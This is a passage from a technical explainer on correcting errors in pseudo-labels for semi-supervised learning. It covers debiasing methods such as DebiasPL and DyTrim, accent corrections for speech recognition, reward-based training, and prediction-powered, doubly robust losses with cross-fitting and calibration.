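A third head represents the worst case by learning to classify the labelled images correctly while disagreeing with the current pseudo-labels as much as possible. Training then adjusts the shared features so that even this head agrees with the pseudo-labels. This pushes the unlabelled images away from the boundary between classes, where a few labelled examples provide little information about the correct class.

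With four labels per class and a pre-trained network, FixMatch scored 53.1 percent on CIFAR-100. Separating the heads raised this to 60.6, and adding the worst-case head raised it to 70.4. The method also helped the 20 classes with the worst pseudo-labels, raising their average accuracy from 1.0 to 34.5 percent.

It still uses the current pseudo-labels as its reference for the unlabelled data. If the main head mislabels a whole cluster of similar images, training can move the cluster further into the wrong class. True labels from the cluster would counteract this, but a small cluster may have none.

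### Subtracting the average prediction

A model that predicts one class too often can be adjusted directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* that pseudo-labels can be imbalanced even when the data are balanced. When CLIP classified ImageNet's roughly balanced training images, it assigned more than 3,500 of them to one class, about three times the true number. They also found that a higher confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse, and they attribute much of the problem to classes that look alike, such as ships and planes.

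Their method, DebiasPL, keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the model's predicted class probabilities on unlabelled images. A classifier first computes a score, or logit, for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. DebiasPL subtracts a multiple of the log average prediction from the logit $g_c(x)$ of each class $c$:

$$\tilde g_c(x) = g_c(x) - \alpha \log \hat p_c.$$

This is the same as dividing each predicted probability by $\hat p_c^{\,\alpha}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in their main experiments.

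Suppose a model's predictions average 80 percent "plane" and 20 percent "ship", and it gives one image a 60 percent chance of being a plane. The adjusted scores are

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.8}} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{for plane}, \qquad \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.2}} \approx 0.89 \quad\text{for ship}.$$

After rescaling, the probabilities are 43 percent for plane and 57 percent for ship, so the pseudo-label changes. An image with a 96 percent probability of being a plane keeps that label, but its adjusted probability is 92 percent, so it no longer passes a threshold of 95 percent. The method therefore changes both the labels and which images are selected. It also modifies the student's loss to require a wider margin for classes the model rarely predicts.

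On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, FixMatch scored 86.1 percent. The adjustment to the pseudo-labels raised this to 93.3, and the margin raised it to 94.6. In an experiment with no human labels, CLIP alone classified 59.6 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Training FixMatch on CLIP's confident predictions lowered accuracy to 55.7 percent, while adding DebiasPL raised it to 68.3. The largest gain in the paper, 26 percentage points on ImageNet with 0.2 percent of the labels, came mostly from adding CLIP as a second source of pseudo-labels. In comparable runs, DebiasPL without CLIP raised accuracy from 43.6 to 47.9 percent, and adding CLIP raised it to 68.2.

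If planes do make up 80 percent of the unlabelled images, the adjustment can replace correct labels with wrong ones. If the model's probabilities are accurate, an image like the one in the example is a plane 60 percent of the time, yet DebiasPL labels it a ship. The adjustment may be worthwhile if the developer wants equal accuracy on every class, but it increases the expected number of errors in the actual population. Some methods avoid this problem by first estimating the true class shares in the unlabelled data.

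### How class imbalance reaches the pseudo-labels

Labelled data often contain many more examples of some classes than of others. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this imbalance spreads. It breaks down the effect that one training step on an image has on the prediction for another image into three factors: the model's current prediction for the other image, the similarity between the network's representations of the two images, and the size and direction of the error on the training image. In FixMatch, true labels and pseudo-labels each contribute such an effect.

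If most labelled images belong to one class, most training steps push the model towards that class. The classifier then assigns it to too many unlabelled images, and training on these pseudo-labels reinforces the bias. To illustrate this, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten 0s and tracked its prediction for a 4. With balanced data, wrong pseudo-labels made the correct answer less likely. With many more 0s than other digits, the network favoured 0 whether the pseudo-labels were right or wrong.

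To measure the accumulated effect, they looked at the network's prediction for a blank image of a single colour, which contains no evidence for any class. They proved that, in a simplified network, the image's colour doesn't affect the prediction, which depends only on constants that the network adds to the class scores. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest, the prediction for a blank image closely matched the class shares in the training data. When they removed the constants, the match disappeared. The proof covers only the class mix at one point in the network's feature space, so the match with the overall class shares is partly an experimental finding.

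This analysis places several existing remedies in one framework. Logit adjustment changes the direction of the training steps, reweighting changes their size, and resampling changes how often each class appears. Cheng and colleagues add a method called DyTrim, which removes easy labelled examples from each class, with a larger share removed from classes that the model gives a higher probability for a black image. DyTrim also skips some unlabelled images.

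The comparison on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 data used balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. FixMatch scored 71.5 percent and DebiasPL 80.6. An earlier method that subtracts the blank-image logits scored 83.6, and DyTrim scored 84.8. Most of the gain over FixMatch thus came from correcting the imbalance at all, and DyTrim improved on the best earlier result by about one point. Adaptive thresholds did not solve the problem, since FlexMatch and FreeMatch, which use them, scored 67.7 and 65.7 percent, below FixMatch with its fixed threshold.

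### What "debiased" means in these methods

Wang and colleagues use "bias" for an imbalance in how often the model predicts each class. Chen and colleagues use it for the gap between the pseudo-labels and the true labels, and point out the difference. In both cases, "debiased" means that the method adjusts predictions or training to reduce errors, not that the loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

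The distinction matters because the student still trains on any remaining errors. In the earlier two-group example, halving the teacher's error in group B would reduce the squared error of that group's estimated mean from 24.5 to about 6.1, still well above the 1.25 from training on labelled data alone.

Correcting class frequencies can also miss the errors entirely. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 ships and 1,000 planes, and the teacher confidently labels 200 sailing boats as planes and 200 seaplanes as ships. Its predictions still average about 50 percent for each class, so DebiasPL subtracts the same number from both logits, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Even when the averages are uneven, DebiasPL applies the same adjustment to every image, so it cannot target the sailing boats. Measuring bias with a blank image has the same limitation, because it can reveal a general preference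 for a class but not an error confined to one group within it.

### Moving an accent correction from one model to another

In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a speech recognition teacher model's typical errors from accents that had true transcripts, and to correct those errors on accents that had none.

They first fine-tuned two copies of the same pre-trained speech recogniser on the "source" accents. One copy, with parameters $\theta_{\text{real}}$, trained on true transcripts, and the other, $\theta_{\text{pseudo}}$, on the teacher's transcripts of the same recordings. The difference between their parameters represents the effect of the teacher's errors. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned a third copy on pseudo-labels for the "target" accents and added a fraction $s$ of this difference:

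$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{pseudo}}).$$

The experiments used recordings of English in ten African accents, split into two sets of five. Each set served as the source in some experiments and as the target in others. The models came from OpenAI's Whisper family, and the main test used the same model as teacher and student. Lin and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the true transcript. It can exceed 100 percent if a model adds many words.

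| Average word error rate (%) | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on true transcripts of source accents | 88.2 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pseudo-labels for target accents | 89.3 | 47.2 |
| The same, with a confidence filter | 88.7 | 48.8 |
| *Pseudo2Real* | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned on true transcripts of target accents | 62.6 | 41.0 |

Confidence filtering made little difference to the averages, which fits the argument that it misses systematic errors. *Pseudo2Real* greatly improved the smaller model and beat fine-tuning on the target accents' true transcripts. In the two accents where Lin and colleagues examined this result, the corrected model added fewer words that nobody had said. Part of the gain may therefore come from suppressing invented words rather than from better recognition of accented speech.

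For the larger model, eight of the ten accents improved over pseudo-label training, but the error rate for Hausa speakers rose from 58.2 to 78.0 percent, a serious harm that is not visible in the average. The method assumes that errors on the source accents recur in the target accents, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be counterproductive when they do not. Applying a fraction of about 0.2 to 0.3 of the correction generally worked best, and larger fractions could increase the error sharply.

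A variant divides the source speakers into eight clusters by the sound of their voices, computes a correction for each cluster and applies the average of the corrections. With Whisper Large as teacher and Small as student, the single correction raised the Hausa error rate from 55.0 to 65.3 percent, and the clustered version lowered it to 53.9 percent. Across five accents, the average error rate fell from 45.3 to 41.9 percent. A correction that pools all the source speakers can therefore be wrong for a particular accent, even when it uses true transcripts.

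### Using pseudo-labels as rewards

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's transcripts unchanged but uses reinforcement learning instead of the ordinary loss, which trains the student to reproduce them word for word. For each recording, the student produces four transcripts, and each gets a higher reward the closer it is to the teacher's. Training makes transcripts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

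This can cancel some of the teacher's errors. Suppose a pseudo-label has ten words, one of them wrong, and none of the student's four transcripts contains the wrong word. Each transcript then loses 0.1 of its reward, so rewards that would have been 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their differences from the average don't change, so the wrong word has no effect on training. But if one of the four transcripts does contain the wrong word, that transcript gains an advantage and training reinforces the error. Kumar and colleagues call the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting".

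The test used telephone calls to banks, with about 54 hours of training audio. The student was already trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, and had a word error rate of 66.4 percent on the calls. Four Whisper models of different quality served as teachers. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Source of training transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Student after ordinary fine-tuning | Student after reward training |
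|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Whisper Small | 17.2 | 20.2 | 12.7 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6 | 18.1 | 12.6 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| True transcripts | 0 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The student made more errors than its teacher in every case after ordinary fine-tuning, but fewer when trained with rewards. Training with rewards on the worst teacher's pseudo-labels gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on the best teacher's. Rewards did not help with true transcripts, which supports the idea that they work by limiting the effect of wrong labels. The results were similar for healthcare and insurance calls.

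After ordinary fine-tuning, the student copied nearly all of the teacher's wrong words. Reward training reduced this copying most for badly garbled transcripts. The student then copied 27 percent of the wrong words when a pseudo-label contained more than ten errors, and 68 percent when it contained one.

The benefit also depends on the student's starting point. Before training, the teacher's wrong words appeared in 10 to 30 percent of the student's transcripts. After ordinary fine-tuning, they appeared in more than 95 percent, and later reward training could only partly reverse the increase. However, a student trained only on English needed ordinary fine-tuning first for languages such as Hindi and Hebrew, because it could not write their scripts and none of its transcripts was close enough to provide a useful reward.

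Whether the student makes the same mistakes as the teacher matters more than the student's initial error rate. Models trained on similar data may mistranscribe an accent in the same way. If they do, the student's transcripts will contain the teacher's errors from the start, and the rewards will strengthen them. Kumar and colleagues report results by teacher, subject and language but not by accent, so their experiments don't show how often this happens.

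## Cancelling the teacher's error with labelled data

The developer also runs the teacher on the labelled examples and compares its pseudo-labels with the true labels. The corrected loss uses the mistakes found there to cancel the expected effect of similar mistakes on the unlabelled data.

### The corrected loss and why it is unbiased

Write $h_\theta(x) = \ell_\theta(x, f(x))$ for the student's loss on an input when the teacher's label stands in for the true one. A developer can compute this for every input, so it has an average over the unlabelled set and another over the labelled set:

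$$L_N^f(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} h_\theta(x_i), \qquad L_n^f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\theta(x_i).$$

The corrected loss adds the difference between these averages to the labelled-only loss, multiplied by the correction weight $\lambda$:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L_n(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[L_N^f(\theta) - L_n^f(\theta)\big].$$

The bracket has an expected value of zero if the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same population and the teacher did not learn from the $n$ labels. To see this, fix $\theta$. The value of $h_\theta(x)$ then depends only on $x$, so its expected value $\bar h$ is the same whichever set $x$ comes from. Both averages in the bracket have this expected value, and therefore

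$$\mathbb{E}[L_\lambda(\theta)] = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,(\bar h - \bar h) = \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The proof does not depend on the teacher's accuracy, so the loss would be unbiased even if the teacher labelled every photograph "dog". The proof also holds for any $\lambda$ that the developer chooses without looking at the labels. Shoham and colleagues apply the same argument to the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, so each step is correct on average.

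The argument so far applies to the loss at a fixed $\theta$, but training chooses $\theta$ using the data, so the trained student can still be biased when the data are limited. Schmutz and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the parameters that minimise the corrected loss converge to the best ones as the labelled and unlabelled sets both grow.

Their version, DeSSL, allows $h_\theta$ to be any function that needs no true label. The model can supply its own pseudo-labels because they depend only on the input when $\theta$ is fixed. $h_\theta$ can also include a confidence threshold. In the ordinary loss, a threshold selects an unrepresentative set of images. The corrected loss also applies the same threshold to the labelled images, so the two selection effects cancel on average.

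### A control variate

Suppose the people in 100 labelled photographs have an average age of 43. The teacher's guesses for them average 38, and its guesses for 10,000 unlabelled photographs average 37. Judging by the teacher's guesses, the labelled people are about a year older than the population, so with $\lambda = 1$ the corrected estimate is $43 + (37 - 38) = 42$. The teacher guesses five years too low, but both of its averages include that error, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

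Rearranging the same sum gives $37 + (43 - 38)$, the teacher's average guess plus its average error on the labelled photographs. The arithmetic is the same whether we think of the method as adjusting an unlucky sample or correcting a biased teacher.

Statisticians call the bracket a control variate. Adding a quantity with mean zero to an estimate leaves its expected value alone but changes its variance, and the variance falls if the added quantity tends to offset the estimate's random error. Schmutz and colleagues work out the size of the effect. For a fixed $\theta$, and writing $\ell$ for the loss on a true label and $h$ for the loss on a pseudo-label, the variance of the corrected loss is

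$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n} + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(h) - \frac{2\lambda}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, h).$$

This is a parabola in $\lambda$, with its lowest point at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{N}{n+N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

where the variance is

$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two losses. With plenty of unlabelled data, a correlation of 0.5 removes about a quarter of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 removes about 80 percent. With perfect correlation, the variance is the same as if all $n+N$ examples had true labels. When the correlation is positive, any $\lambda$ between 0 and $2\lambda^*$ gives a lower variance than labelled-only training, so a rough choice is often good enough. A $\lambda$ above $2\lambda^*$ gives a higher variance.

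Schmutz and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on 4,000 labels, then split the test images 100 times into 40 labelled and 9,960 unlabelled ones and estimated the network's risk from each split. The corrected estimates were centred on the true risk for every $\lambda$, and at $\lambda^*$ they varied less than the labelled-only estimates. They calculated $\lambda^*$ using labels for the whole test set, which a developer would not have in practice.

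Estimating $\lambda^*$ from the training labels makes $\lambda$ depend on those labels, which violates a condition of the proof and brings back some bias. Using a separate validation set avoids this but leaves fewer labels for training. The best value also changes with $\theta$, so in principle it needs recalculating at every step. Schmutz and colleagues tried to estimate it from a few labels and found the results unsatisfactory. Shoham and colleagues instead use a rule that adjusts $\lambda$ throughout training.

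### One formula under several names

Several research groups arrived at this loss from different directions, and their methods differ mainly in how they set $\lambda$.

| Method | Correction weight, $\lambda$ | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only training | 0 | Training |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | Confidence intervals |
| PPI++ | Estimated, to minimise the variance | Confidence intervals |
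| DeSSL | Set by the developer | Training, usually on the model's own pseudo-labels |
| Doubly robust self-training | $N/(n+N)$ | Training with a fixed teacher |

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference in 2023 to give valid confidence intervals for quantities such as averages and regression coefficients when most labels come from a model. They added the adjustable weight in PPI++ because an inaccurate teacher can make the intervals wider than those from the true labels alone.

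Zhu and colleagues reached the loss by changing one coefficient. They rewrite the ordinary pseudo-label loss as the result of two operations: give every example a pseudo-label, then swap in the true labels where they exist. The terms that make the swap have a weight of $1/(n+N)$ in the ordinary loss. Zhu and colleagues raise this weight to $1/n$:

$$L_{\text{DR}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} h_\theta(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) - h_\theta(x_i)\big].$$

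The first sum includes the labelled inputs. Splitting it into its labelled and unlabelled parts gives

$$L_{\text{DR}}(\theta) = L_n(\theta) + \frac{N}{n+N}\big[L_N^f(\theta) - L_n^f(\theta)\big],$$

which is the corrected loss with $\lambda = N/(n+N)$. When unlabelled data are plentiful, this is almost the same as $\lambda = 1$.

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* that survey statisticians know the prediction-powered average as the difference estimator. For example, a statistical office might have an old register of every farm's size and new measurements of a few hundred farms. It can estimate the current average size by averaging the register and adding the average of measured size minus registered size on the measured farms.

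Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, trace the idea through the statistics of missing data, in particular to a method that Robins and colleagues published in 1994 under the name augmented inverse-probability weighting. For an average, it has the form

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}\left[f(x_i) + \frac{r_i}{\pi}\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\right],$$

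where $r_i$ is 1 for a labelled example and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that an example has a label. Every example contributes the teacher's prediction. Each labelled example also contributes the teacher's error on it, multiplied by $1/\pi$ so that it stands in for the unlabelled examples too. With $\pi = n/(n+N)$, this is the corrected average at $\lambda = N/(n+N)$.

Statisticians call such methods doubly robust because they give the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are right. When labels are missing completely at random, the labelling probability is the labelled share of the data, so the second condition always holds and the teacher can be arbitrarily bad. If some kinds of example are more likely to be labelled than others, each labelled example needs its own importance weight.

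Van der Laan and van der Laan also equate PPI++ with a 2008 method for choosing the multiplier on the predictions. Randomised trials pose the same statistical problem, since researchers observe the outcome under treatment only for the patients who received it. Prediction-powered inference's protection against a bad teacher was not new, but it brought these tools to a wider audience and provided accessible software.

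### What the guarantees cover

Zhu and colleagues prove a result about the gradient of their loss at $\theta^*$, the parameters with the lowest risk. The gradient of the risk is zero there, so a good training loss should have a gradient close to zero at the same point. Let $d$ be the number of parameters and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. Let $\Sigma_Y$, $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_{Y-f}$ be the covariance matrices, at $\theta^*$, of the gradient with true labels, the gradient with pseudo-labels and the difference between the two. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the smaller of

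$$\|\Sigma_f\|\sqrt{\frac{d}{(n+N)\delta}} + \|\Sigma_{Y-f}\|\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\delta}}$$

and

$$\|\Sigma_f\|\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{(n+N)\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n\delta}}\right) + \|\Sigma_Y\|\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\delta}}.$$

If the teacher is perfect, $\Sigma_{Y-f}$ is zero and the gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n+N}$, as if every example had a true label. With any other teacher, it still shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the ordinary loss, the gradient at $\theta^*$ can stay above a fixed value however much data the developer collects.

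Because $\Sigma_{Y-f}$ is a covariance, it measures how much the teacher's error varies, not how large it is. When the task is to estimate an average, a teacher that is always five too low is therefore as good as one that makes no errors.

A convex loss has a single basin, so the result implies that the trained parameters approach $\theta^*$. A neural network's loss has many basins, so the theorem shows only that $\theta^*$ is close to being a stationary point, not that training will find it.

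An unbiased loss does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a teacher's guesses vary as much as the true labels but are unrelated to them. With $\lambda = 1$ and plenty of unlabelled data, the corrected average has twice the variance of the labelled-only average, at any sample size. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as never worse than labelled-only training in large samples, which is true of the rate at which the error shrinks but not of its size. Choosing $\lambda$ well removes the problem, since the best $\lambda$ for such a teacher is zero.

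*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the student's squared error at a rate of $1/(n+N)$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the quality of the teacher. But the constant in this bound includes the ratio $(n+N)/n$, which the paper treats as limited. If the developer has 100 labels and keeps adding unlabelled data, that ratio grows without limit, and with a useless teacher the developer still has only the information in 100 labels.

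### The two groups again

In the earlier two-group example, the teacher's guesses have a variance of 25, of which 21 comes from the predictable variation in the labels and 4 from the offset of 5 in group B. Their covariance with the true labels is 21. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the squared error of the corrected average is

$$0.25 - 0.42\,\lambda + 0.2525\,\lambda^2.$$

The corrected average has a squared error of 0.083 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.075 at the best value, $\lambda = 0.83$. The squared error is 0.25 for labelled-only training and 0.98 for the ordinary pseudo-label loss. Labelled-only training would need about 330 true labels to reach 0.075.

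| Unlabelled examples, $N$ | Ordinary loss | Corrected, $\lambda = 1$ | Corrected, $\lambda = N/(n+N)$ | Corrected, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| 1,000 | 0.849 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 0.983 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

More unlabelled data now reduces the error instead of increasing it. With only 100 unlabelled examples, $\lambda = 1$ does worse than the true labels alone, because the teacher's average over so few inputs is noisy. The weight $N/(n+N)$ avoids this problem by falling to one half. Even with infinitely many unlabelled examples, the error would not fall below 0.074, because the correction still depends on 100 labelled examples.

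These figures are for the whole population, and results can differ widely between groups. The teacher's average error is $-1$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the correction in effect adds about 1 to every prediction. If the developer uses the adjusted predictions to estimate each group's mean, group A's estimate, which was right before, is now 1 too high, and group B's is still 4 too low. The correction fixes the average error, but both groups' estimates are worse than with labelled-only training. The squared errors are about 1.1 for group A and 16 for group B, compared with 0.31 and 1.25 for labelled-only training.

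A student that predicts a separate number for each group does much better. If each group makes up the same share of the labelled and unlabelled sets, the corrected loss splits into one corrected loss per group, and each group's labelled examples correct the teacher's error in that group. At $\lambda = 1$, the squared error is then about 0.05 for group A and 0.21 for group B, both well below the labelled-only figures.

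The student can therefore learn different corrections only for inputs it can tell apart. A speech recogniser can learn a separate correction for each of two accents if it can represent the difference between them. If it lacks the relevant input, or is too simple to use it, it has to apply the same correction to every speaker.

### When the teacher has already seen the labels

In many projects, the teacher learns from the same labelled examples that the loss later uses to measure the teacher's errors, so those errors are smaller than they would be on new data. Lee and Kim call this "double dipping".

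The extreme case is a teacher that has memorised its training set, so that $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every labelled example. Then $L_n^f$ equals $L_n$, and the corrected loss becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_n(\theta) + \lambda\,L_N^f(\theta).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the student trains only on pseudo-labels. At $\lambda = N/(n+N)$, the loss equals the ordinary pseudo-label loss and has the same bias. This case is plausible because large neural networks can memorise their training data.

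If the teacher has partly memorised the labelled examples, the correction removes only part of its error. In the two-group example, if the teacher is 5 too low on new examples from group B but only 2.5 too low on the labelled ones, the correction removes half of the offset. Group B's squared error is then above 6, compared with 1.25 for labelled-only training.

When the same labels both train the teacher and correct its error, simple teachers are much safer, because a linear model with a few coefficients cannot memorise thousands of labels. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier result for estimating an average with a linear regression as the teacher. In large samples, the corrected average is still unbiased and has a lower variance than the labelled-only average.

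For flexible teachers, the usual solution is to train the teacher and correct the loss with separate labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest data splitting, which uses half of the labelled examples to train the teacher and the other half in the corrected loss. The proof of unbiasedness then holds again, but each task has only half the labels.

Cross-fitting uses the labels more fully. Lee and Kim describe it in these steps:

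1. Divide the labelled examples into $K$ parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a teacher on the other $K-1$ folds.
3. Measure the error on each labelled example with the teacher that did not see it.
4. Label the unlabelled data with the average of the $K$ teachers, or with one teacher trained on all the labels.

Every label now helps both to train and to correct teachers, but no teacher is corrected with labels it was trained on. When the quantity being estimated is an average and the folds are of equal size, averaging the $K$ teachers keeps the expected value of the bracket at exactly zero. A single teacher trained on all the labels may differ slightly from the teachers whose errors the developer measured.

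Lee and Kim prove that the cross-fitted average converges to the truth as long as the teachers' errors stay bounded. If the teachers also converge to the true expected label at each input, however slowly, the estimate has the lowest variance possible in large samples. Cross-fitting takes more computation because the developer has to train $K$ teachers. Lee and Kim also offer an alternative that trains one teacher on all the labels and adjusts the estimated variance to account for reusing them. They derive this adjustment for one kind of smooth regression model and note that other models would need their own.

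A teacher from outside the project avoids double dipping if it has not learned from the same labels. Pham and colleagues tested both an outside teacher and self-training on image generators, using pairs of images labelled with the one a person preferred. With a separate vision-language model as the teacher, the correction raised PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, from 21.71 to 21.91. With self-training, it raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. Double dipping may explain the smaller gain, but there was also less error to correct, because the self-trained labels agreed with people's choices 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the vision-language model's labels.

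### Overshoot and instability

The subtracted term causes a different problem when the student is flexible enough to fit individual examples. Suppose the loss is squared error and the student can choose its prediction $t$ at one labelled input without affecting its predictions elsewhere. The part of the corrected loss that depends on $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[(t-y)^2 - \lambda\,(t-f)^2\Big].$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, the minimum is at

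$$t = f + \frac{y - f}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = N/(n+N)$, this becomes

$$t = f + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(y-f).$$

Pham and colleagues derive the same expression as a new target label for each labelled example. Unless the pseudo-label and the true label agree, the new target overshoots the true label, in the direction away from the pseudo-label. Suppose a person is 35, the teacher predicts 34, and there are 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled photographs. The teacher's one-year error is multiplied by 101, so the student's best prediction for this person is 34 + 101 = 135. On the unlabelled photographs, the same student copies the teacher.

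The average of all these predictions is still the corrected average, but the student has applied the whole correction for 10,100 photographs to just 100 of them, where it doesn't help. A student with one number per group cannot do this, because the same number has to fit many labelled and unlabelled examples at once.

At $\lambda = 1$, the squared terms in $t$ cancel, so the loss is linear in $t$. Unless the teacher is exactly right, the loss falls without limit as the prediction moves away from the pseudo-label, so there is no best prediction.

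Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. It can rise without limit, so subtracting it is riskier. Suppose the true label is class 1 and the teacher gives class 1 a probability of 0.8. With the same numbers of examples, the target for the probability of class 1 is $0.8 + 101 \times 0.2 = 21$. If the student gives class 1 a probability of $p$, its loss on this example is

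$$-21\log p + 20\log(1-p),$$

which goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 1. The teacher was right about the class here, and merely less than certain. A confidently wrong pseudo-label has the same effect.

An ordinary loss cannot go below zero, which limits how far overfitting can lower it. The corrected loss has no such limit, so a flexible student can keep lowering its training loss forever by making more extreme predictions on a few labelled examples. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that the expected loss equals the true risk.

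A model that supplies its own hard pseudo-labels is better protected, because the loss that the formula subtracts can never exceed $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This follows from the model's most likely class always having a probability of at least $1/K$. The bound no longer holds if the pseudo-label comes from a different version of the image, as in FixMatch. Schmutz and colleagues regard the subtracted term as useful because it discourages the model from being too confident on the labelled data, and they cite earlier work in which penalising confidence improved supervised training.

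Zhu and colleagues met instability in practice. In preliminary experiments, minimising their loss directly sometimes failed to train stably, so they introduced the correction gradually. In training pass $t$ of $T$, they used

$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}h_\theta(x_i) + \alpha_t\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_\theta(x_i)\right], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

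Early in training, the student learns almost entirely from pseudo-labels, and the correction reaches full strength only at the end. For object detection in driving scenes, the correction was applied only in the final pass. The paper does not diagnose the instability, but overshoot is a plausible cause. A short period at full strength also gives the student less time to fit individual labelled examples.

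The schedule mattered more than the correction itself in their comparison on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At four different labelled shares, applying the full correction from the start gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary loss. The gradual schedule gained between 2.6 and 2.9 points. However, the loss is biased whenever $\alpha_t$ is below 1, because its expected value is then

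$$(1-\alpha_t)\,\bar h + \alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The theory that motivates the method therefore applies only to the end of training, and it cannot explain why the schedule helps so much.

Lowering $\lambda$ limits overshoot without adding bias. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the multiplier on the teacher's error is 2 instead of 101. Pham and colleagues get this value by putting equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled pairs in each training batch. The student then gains less from an accurate teacher, so the added stability comes with higher variance.

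### Calibrating the teacher first

Lee and Kim asked how much better any method could do. For an average, and with $\lambda = N/(n+N)$, they split the variance of the corrected estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n+N} + \frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f(X))}{n+N}.$$

The first part would remain even if every example had a true label. The second part comes from the missing labels and depends on how much the teacher's error varies. In the two-group example, the parts are 0.002 and 0.079, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the teacher.

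The corrected estimate provably reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance if the teacher predicts the expected label at each input. The teacher doesn't have to predict each label exactly, which would be impossible when labels are noisy. For other losses, the gradient with the pseudo-label has to match the expected gradient with the true label. With cross-entropy, accurate class probabilities meet this condition, but rounding them to the most likely class generally breaks it, which is an argument for soft pseudo-labels.

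In the two-group example, the lower limit is 0.042, compared with 0.075 at the best single $\lambda$. The difference comes from the offset in group B. Estimating each group's mean with its own correction and then combining the two estimates reaches the limit.

Van der Laan and van der Laan calibrate the teacher's predictions on the labelled data before using them. A teacher that estimates age may rank people correctly but guess too high for the young and too low for the old. Its errors then vary with age, which raises the variance of the corrected average. Calibration replaces each prediction with a value closer to the average true label of the examples given that prediction, without retraining the teacher.

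Linear calibration fits a straight line, $a + b\,f(x)$, to the true labels. The fitted values then match the labels on average over the labelled set, so the estimate is the average calibrated prediction over all the inputs, with no further correction. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that this is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. In the two-group example, the slope of the line is 0.84, almost the same as the best $\lambda$. The labels are used twice here too, but a line with only two parameters cannot fit each one exactly.

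Isotonic calibration replaces the line with a non-decreasing step function. It can correct a teacher that is accurate in the middle of the range and wrong at the ends, and it has the lowest large-sample variance of any non-decreasing conversion. However, it uses only the prediction. If the teacher predicts 30 for one person from group A and one from group B, both get the same calibrated value, even if the teacher's predictions are systematically too low in only one group.

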